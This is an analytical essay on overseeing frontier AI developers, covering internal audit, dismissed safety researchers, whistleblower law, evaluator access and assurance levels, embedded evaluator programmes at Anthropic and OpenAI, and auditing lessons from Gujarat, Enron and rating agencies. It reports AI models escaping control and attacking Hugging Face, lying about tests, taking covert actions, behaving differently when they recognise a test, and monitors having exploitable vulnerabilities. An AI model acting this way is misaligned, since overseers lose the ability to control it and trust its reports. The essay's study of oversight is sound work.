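In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the best recent evidence for internal oversight. The company's own testers found a serious fault before the public could use the model, and OpenAI gave up a valuable release even though no American regulator could have refused to certify it.

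It is less clear that internal oversight would have produced the same decision in an ordinary year. The Hugging Face attack was less than three months old, and another escape by an OpenAI model would have been disastrous for the company. A company may cancel a release because an executive fears lawsuits or because a committee overrules its executives. A better test would be a case in which the internal overseers won even though the evidence was less clear and nobody outside was watching. Such cases may well exist, but companies rarely have a reason to publicise them. A company that shelves a public release can also still use the model internally.

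A company can also change the rule that its overseers enforce. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its systems are and argues that its safeguards suffice.

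There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models and less influence for the people most worried about them. A promise that a company would break under pressure may also be worse than a modest one that it keeps. But the pledge was meant for exactly the situation in which a company would fall behind competitors by pausing, and a developer in a close race can nearly always say that it lacks a significant lead.

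Whichever side is right, an internal auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard that the company can change. If Anthropic had continued training without adequate safeguards in 2025, an internal auditor could have reported a breach of the pledge. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, the same auditor could find that the same conduct complied. She could advise the board against changing the policy, but she could not prevent the change.

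### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. The company and the former employees disagree about why they were dismissed.

In its first statement, carried by Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. The company later said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the firings had nothing to do with raising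 safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that they agreed with the three on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

The former employees call these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

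Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information and also be unwelcome for other reasons. A company that holds dangerous secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But the dismissals can discourage other staff even if OpenAI was justified, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. The three warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's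 board members and several of its oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI could have reduced the damage without revealing any secrets by giving each employee written reasons and asking a director from outside management to review the evidence before the dismissals took effect. The three lines model would not have required these steps. It gives the board control over dismissing the head of audit, but management can still dismiss ordinary researchers and engineers, who are most likely to see a problem first.

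### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection is meant to cover employees who report a danger. They know things that an outside investigator may not know to ask about. Someone who had worked on OpenAI's systems could tell California's attorney general which logs exist, who read them and what is missing from a selection of them.

Fear and loyalty keep employees quiet. Schuett imagines an engineer who is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. He suggests that she could report to internal auditors, who are independent of management and can go to the board. Because they work inside the company, she would not have to take dangerous information outside. This is a sensible first step, but it won't help if the board agrees with the head of research.

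Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some employees who take safety concerns outside their company. It covers those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform their directors every quarter.

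If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule would help someone in Korbak's position only if his warnings concerned a danger the act covers. The act's list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators, so a researcher who tells METR something her employer regards as confidential may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general the same thing.

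This gap matters more as developers invite evaluators to work inside their companies. In November 2026, Apollo Research said its evaluators embedded at OpenAI must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who fears her manager is unlikely to want the company to arrange the meeting.

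Stronger protection for whistleblowers has drawbacks. Some reports will be mistaken, a few will be malicious, and an employee who is being dismissed for good reasons may claim to be a whistleblower. Telling the press about a security weakness can also help attackers. These are good reasons to give employees a confidential route to an official who understands the technology. The protection should still cover people who had reasonable grounds but turned out to be wrong, because otherwise few will report a danger while it is still uncertain.

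### Why a good internal overseer still needs outsiders

An internal overseer can do things that an outsider would struggle to do. She can question a project before training begins, monitor a model that the company uses only internally, and check month after month whether a promised fix still works. She knows which team tends to leave out awkward results. If she has the authority, she can stop a test within minutes. A developer with no such person will probably make poor use of outside evaluators too, because nobody will be responsible for acting on what they find.

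An overseer inside the company gets her authority from the board, but the people most exposed to a dangerous model did not choose the board. If she tells the directors that a release carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of serious harm to strangers, she still cannot decide for those strangers that the risk is acceptable. Her private assurance also will not persuade a rival that it is safe to slow down. The rival needs to hear that from someone the developer could not have silenced, and who can compare the developer with other companies.

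Internal oversight is necessary but not enough for systems that could do great harm outside the company. Developers could make it more useful to outsiders by letting the head of audit send full reports to a regulator, including the findings that management rejected. The regulator could then spend its limited time on those disagreements.

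## What do outside evaluators get to see?

An outside evaluator's access can range from using the same product as any customer to working in the developer's offices. If a developer claims that its new coding agent does not deceive the people it works for, how firmly an evaluator can confirm or reject that claim depends on how much the developer lets her see.

### From the public product to a desk in the building

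With only the *public product*, she gives the agent tasks as a customer would and checks its reports for lies, such as a claim to have run a test that it never ran. One clear lie would refute the developer's claim, and she can publish it without permission. She learns much less from finding no lies, because she does not know which version of the model she has been using or what hidden instructions it was given, and the developer may change either the next day. If she were looking for a dangerous skill instead, such as writing attack code, she could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter had blocked its answer.

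*Early model access* removes some of this uncertainty. The developer lets her test checkpoints (saved versions of a model) before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since the launch of GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. Some evaluators can also use a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary for estimating the worst a system could do if its safeguards failed. Testing before release gives the developer time to act on what she finds, but she has to trust that customers will receive the model she tested.

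Visible reasoning helps an evaluator tell a lie from a mistake. Frontier models commonly write out a chain of thought before they act, and outsiders usually need special permission to read it in full. If an agent reports that its code passed a test it had failed, the report looks the same whether the agent lied or made a mistake, but the reasoning may show that the agent had seen the failure. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on tests the company designed with the evaluator Apollo Research, acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

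Evaluators can partly check what a model writes by examining its *internals*, which include its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it works). They can search these for signs of deception, or train the model a little further to see whether it has an ability it did not show in ordinary tests. Access is "black-box" if evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs, "white-box" if they can examine everything inside it, and "grey-box" if they get something in between.

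Tests show an outside evaluator how the agent behaves, while training records and staff interviews can show her why. If training rewarded the agent whenever an automatic checker accepted its report, she has reason to suspect a kind of deception that her tests have not yet found. Records can also reveal tests that the developer ran but left out of its published account. But she has to request this material, so she cannot ask for a log she has never heard of, and an employee of the developer decides what to send her.

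*Employee-like access* lets an outside evaluator search the code, follow a surprising result from one system to another and ask the company's engineers what it means. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR argued in October 2026 that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. With such access, an evaluator can say that she looked where deception would probably have left traces and found none, which is a much stronger claim than that the agent passed her tests. She could still miss something that people at the company deliberately hid.

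### What a test of the finished model misses

Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many models at any time, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than anything it sells. OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack was one such research version. An evaluator can therefore correctly conclude that the best-known product is well controlled and still miss the company's most dangerous system.

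For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR reviewed companies instead of individual releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. It wrote a private report for each participant as well as the public one. Readers of the public report can learn about systems they will never use, but the participants approved which non-public information it could include.

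Testing the model alone can also mislead because a system's safety depends on how its parts work together. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window but helps to cause harm when other software links its answers into a long series of actions. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe, but they offer no protection if a thief copies the weights and runs the model without them.

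Controls also depend on *company procedures*. Someone has to install the version that the evaluator examined, read the alerts and stop the system when an alert is serious. To learn how a company would handle something like the June alert at OpenAI, an evaluator needs to see the company's release checklists and records of past alerts and talk to the people on call, because she cannot find this out by questioning the model.

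*Short test windows* also limit what evaluators can find. Getting a model to show everything it can do takes skill and patience, and a better prompt or a new tool may bring out an ability that weeks of testing did not. After release, users have months to find such abilities. When an evaluator reports finding no dangerous ability in three weeks, readers should consider the length of the test when they interpret the result.

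The hardest problem may be that models can recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at noticing when they are being evaluated. Some of the improvement might therefore appear only when the models think they are being tested, and evaluators cannot tell how much from the size of the drop.

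Running more tests of the same kind would not settle this. Access to the model's reasoning would help, because an evaluator could look for remarks about being tested. Records of ordinary work inside the company would probably help more, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there. So as models get better at spotting tests, evaluators will need to rely less on testing and more on the developer's records, which are harder to obtain.

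### Four levels of assurance

Insurers and regulators need to know how much they are still taking on trust. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

An audit at *AAL-1*, or limited assurance, covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of the model, can read its reasoning and can switch off some filters. She also sees a few internal documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious discrepancies between a company's policies and its paperwork. She takes almost everything else on trust, including that staff do what the documents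 describe and that the company has no undisclosed systems.

*AAL-2*, or moderate assurance, takes months and extends to the company's general practices. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of release decisions and past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments. She also checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. She relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself and can discover sloppy work or a flattering selection of test results. She still has to assume that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and in January 2026 they thought it could be feasible by the middle of that year if companies invested in it.

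At *AAL-3*, or high assurance, auditors stay for years. They have white-box access to every model and can examine any decision and interview anyone relevant. They also track the company's use of computing power, because a large secret training run would leave an unexplained gap in the accounts. Someone other than the company pays them. The audit still depends on trust that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A very suspicious outsider could not rely on it when the stakes were extreme, because a sophisticated deception might compromise the monitoring itself.

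*AAL-4*, or very high assurance, is meant for that outsider. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and imagine the United States and China using it to verify an agreement on AI safety. AAL-4 would need logs that nobody can alter without detection, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Even then, everyone would have to trust that well-studied encryption has no unknown flaw and that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat.

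Brundage and colleagues give a very rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are modest amounts for a frontier developer. The larger obstacles are likely to be a shortage of qualified people, unfinished technology and companies' reluctance to open their records.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

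An outsider can test the argument in a developer's risk report without repeating all the work behind it. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report, on risks from automated research and development. The worry is that AI systems may take over much of the work of building better AI systems, so that progress outruns people's ability to check it. Anthropic's case used internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up, and a survey about how its models were used inside the company. The published report summarised the survey's results. Anthropic also gave METR non-public material, and METR drew on information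 from an earlier review.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys.

The other main disagreement was about logic. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers would not rule this out. For example, if people still led every project at a laboratory but AI let each team work three times as fast, new models would arrive three times as often and the safety staff would have a third of the time to examine each one.

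METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. However, the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. Readers can see where a paragraph has been blacked out, but not what a summary omits. The public may therefore be unable to check a report even when it has no redactions.

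This review is good evidence that an invited outsider can publicly reject a developer's reasoning on an important question. Anthropic also kept working with METR and gave it much deeper access five months later. But METR's finding does not mean that the risk was high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. METR was also judging Anthropic's own case, largely from evidence that Anthropic had chosen to share, and a company that wanted to mislead a reviewer could exploit this. Attacking a system directly gives a different kind of evidence. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

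### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access.

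Anthropic announced its programme the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment, the study of whether AI systems do what their developers intend. METR has the highest of three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest.

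OpenAI named its evaluators a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR will look for misbehaviour by models and weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

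The terms differ considerably. The table's information on Anthropic's terms comes from CNA and UA.News. Its information on OpenAI's comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio, and statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | Publication rights | Redactions |
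|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow questions; SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Not reported | Not reported | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic approves the whole text |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Not reported | Not reported | No approval needed | Evaluators can publicly challenge them |
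| Anthropic, third tier (six METR staff) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Not reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories only; METR can publicly challenge them |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (six people) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves; contact with others must involve the company | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable |
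| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitoring | Not reported | Not reported | Can publish after redaction | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce controls the text, but can publish nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
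| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Publishes what it learns as work proceeds | Confidential information |

Of these evaluators, METR at Anthropic is the best placed to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. It can move between risks, incidents and company practices, while each evaluator at OpenAI has a more specific assignment, although METR will set its own priorities there within the chosen training run. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, METR's access at Anthropic could plausibly support an AAL-2 audit if it lasts for months. It falls short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything, including the architecture. Transluce's six-week access to selected models and tests seems closer to AAL-1, although Transluce will see more internal material than that level requires.

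Under Apollo's rule about employees, it can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If an engineer says that her team routinely ignores a certain alert, for example, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony against itself. Facts that staff know but nobody has written down are the hardest to establish independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

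The restriction on Transluce is more troubling because Transluce can publish results only about released models, even though it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The public would learn nothing from this assessment about models like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The work could still make OpenAI safer, because the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, will receive the complete findings. But outsiders would have to trust the committee to act on them.

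Redactions are easier to defend if evaluators can say what effect they had. Transluce, Apollo and METR's team at Anthropic have some right to do this. A delay before publication can also be reasonable, because announcing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that time to fix problems before publication was among the seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September. Without a firm deadline, however, a company could use the delay to postpone bad news until after a release.

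### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. This is probably the strongest evidence in the dispute, because Transluce negotiated that access and has good reason to stay on good terms with its host.

Others criticised the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI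 had set different terms for each evaluator and had the final say on much of what they could investigate. It also reported that OpenAI describes METR's assignment as less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen to suit the most important safety claims. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but the evaluators still don't have the access an employee would. An employee who found something odd in a training run could ask whoever wrote the code, while an Apollo evaluator may first have to involve the company.

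OpenAI has therefore not met the pledge, though it still may. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission, but agrees that it falls short. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He takes this as a sign of retreat but hopes he is wrong.

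Companies have reason to be careful, since an evaluator who has seen everything could later take what she knows to a rival. Anthropic had the same worry, so it withheld a few kinds of information, including the architecture of its models, and opened most of the rest. Anthropic's approach makes it harder to argue that protecting trade secrets requires approving each conversation in advance.

OpenAI had already tried deeper access on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities.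 OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

The November agreements are more open about redactions than that pilot was. Transluce can also request more access as it works, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives Transluce broader and deeper access, but they have not yet settled the details.

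## Who chooses, pays and checks the overseers?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators they let in, and either company can decline to invite them back. Factories, banks and listed companies often pick their own auditors too, so there is some evidence from other industries about how being chosen by the company affects what auditors report. The best evidence comes from western India, where economists persuaded a state regulator to try a different way of appointing and paying pollution auditors.

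### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false readings. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

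The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile makers, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each plant had to use. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings were furthest from the re-checks received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

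Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, with most readings just below it, but re-checks found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

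Truthful audits then led the plants to pollute less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because wastewater was cleaner. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over a limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

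Because every plant in the new system got all four changes, the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

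The result's implications for AI are less clear. A second chemist can take a sample from the same pipe and compare the numbers, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. The auditors in the trial also knew how to do the job and often chose not to, whereas an honest AI evaluator may miss a danger. And the lottery depended on having enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms were working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use.

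The failure of Gujarat's old system is probably more relevant to AI than the success of the new one. The old system already had professional qualifications, limits on repeat business and a threat of decertification, but plants could still look for a more obliging auditor, and more than a quarter of the readings were false.

### Enron and the credit rating agencies

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so a partner who refused to sign the accounts would have risked more than the audit fee. Clients left Andersen after the scandal, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

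This apparently strong deterrent may have worked only once. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He contrasts Andersen's fate with a fine of $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. A regulator of AI auditors would face the same difficulty sooner, because there are only a handful of qualified evaluators and striking one off would leave some developers with nobody to examine them.

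Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a competitor. An agency that refused the top rating would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for inflated ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

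Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support this account. One found that, within a single agency, staff who monitored ratings afterwards judged these securities more accurately than staff who dealt with the business side, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

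Another cause of the bad ratings was that the agencies underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when photocopiers made it easy to share a rating without buying it. AI audits have a similar problem, because anyone can read a public report without helping to pay for it. Unless a government or a charity steps in, the developer is often the only party willing to pay.

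### Evaluators' money and their need for access

Some AI evaluators avoid the problem of fees by not charging developers. METR, for example, relies on donations, including about $17 million pledged in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme. But it still needs developers to give it access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

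METR admitted a similar concern in its report on the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that paying evaluators from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would solve only part of the problem for AI. An evaluator with a guaranteed salary can still lose access, which would leave her little to report. The power to appoint evaluators, and to send them back in after an unwelcome report, is likely to matter more than who pays them.

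The small number of developers makes this dependence worse. A Gujarat audit team could work for up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose one. An evaluator who specialises in unreleased frontier models has only a few developers to work with. Duflo and colleagues note that in a market with few auditors, each has more reason to protect its reputation for accuracy, but they add that in recent American history even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reporting reliable without a regulator.

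There are also too few evaluators. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both relying on METR. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues argue that a proper evaluation also needs experts in subjects such as mental health, privacy and physical safety. One small organisation is unlikely to employ all of them.

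Money would help to train more evaluators, but only slowly, because it takes a long time to learn to find hidden flaws in a frontier model. The sums are modest for this industry. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. A moderately thorough audit would cost about $1 million at the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million.

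Large professional firms have more staff, but they have the same conflict of interest that Andersen had. The consulting firm Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude models to businesses, and planned to train about 30,000 of its employees to use them. If a firm with that kind of stake also audited Anthropic, a harsh report could cost it far more than the audit fee. Putting the auditors in a separate unit would help protect confidential information, but the same owners would still profit from both businesses.

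In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking for common standards. They want developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to give several groups of evaluators the same access its own safety employees have. Each group would then take a greater risk by softening a finding, because another group might publish it. Anthropic came close to what the letter asks for only in its terms with METR that autumn, and OpenAI did not come close in its terms with any of its four groups.

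### Four ways to organise oversight

Developers could keep choosing their own auditors, or governments could license private verifiers for developers to choose from. A government could also test systems itself, or the industry could set up a body to inspect its members. The table compares these designs in their simplest forms.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can punish | How it can fail |
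|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen auditor | The developer | The developer, or donors if the auditor takes no fee | Courts or regulators, if a law covers the audit | The developer picks a lenient auditor or keeps awkward questions out of the contract |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a list the government approves | The developer | The government can withdraw the verifier's licence; the verifier can refuse to certify the developer | Verifiers compete to be quick and lenient, and the government hesitates to strike any of them off |
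| Government tester | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government, if the law lets it fine developers or stop a release | Politicians interfere or cut the budget, or the tester comes to rely on developers' expertise |
| Industry standards body | The member companies jointly | Members, through fees | The body can criticise or expel a member | Members agree on weak standards, and careless companies stay out |

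*Company-chosen auditors* are the quickest to arrange, and almost everything the public has learned from outside evaluators of frontier models has come from evaluators the developers invited. They work best when the developer wants to find its own faults and offer the least protection when it wants reassurance, which is when it most needs an auditor.

A *government tester* does not depend on clients for its income. It can also combine its tests with secret intelligence, such as how foreign spies might steal a model. But the British and American institutes test models largely by agreement with developers, and neither can forbid a release, so they too have reason to stay on good terms with developers. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a government tester that loses its best people may become as dependent on developers as the Federal Aviation Administration was on Boeing.

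An *industry body* can draw on the expertise of all its members. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect members' plants. The operators take part because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and they have a further reason to listen because a federal regulator can shut down a reactor. AI developers may also fear a rival's accident after the events of 2026, but American developers have no such regulator. They also compete much more directly than power stations in different regions, so a company might use an inspection to slow down a rival or learn its methods.

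A government could combine parts of these designs by appointing private evaluators, paying them from a levy on developers and re-checking some of their work. This would come closest to the system that succeeded in Gujarat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluations, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would work better if its managers also chose the evaluators. They would probably have to appoint evaluators for several years at a time, because it takes months to learn how a frontier developer works. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing.

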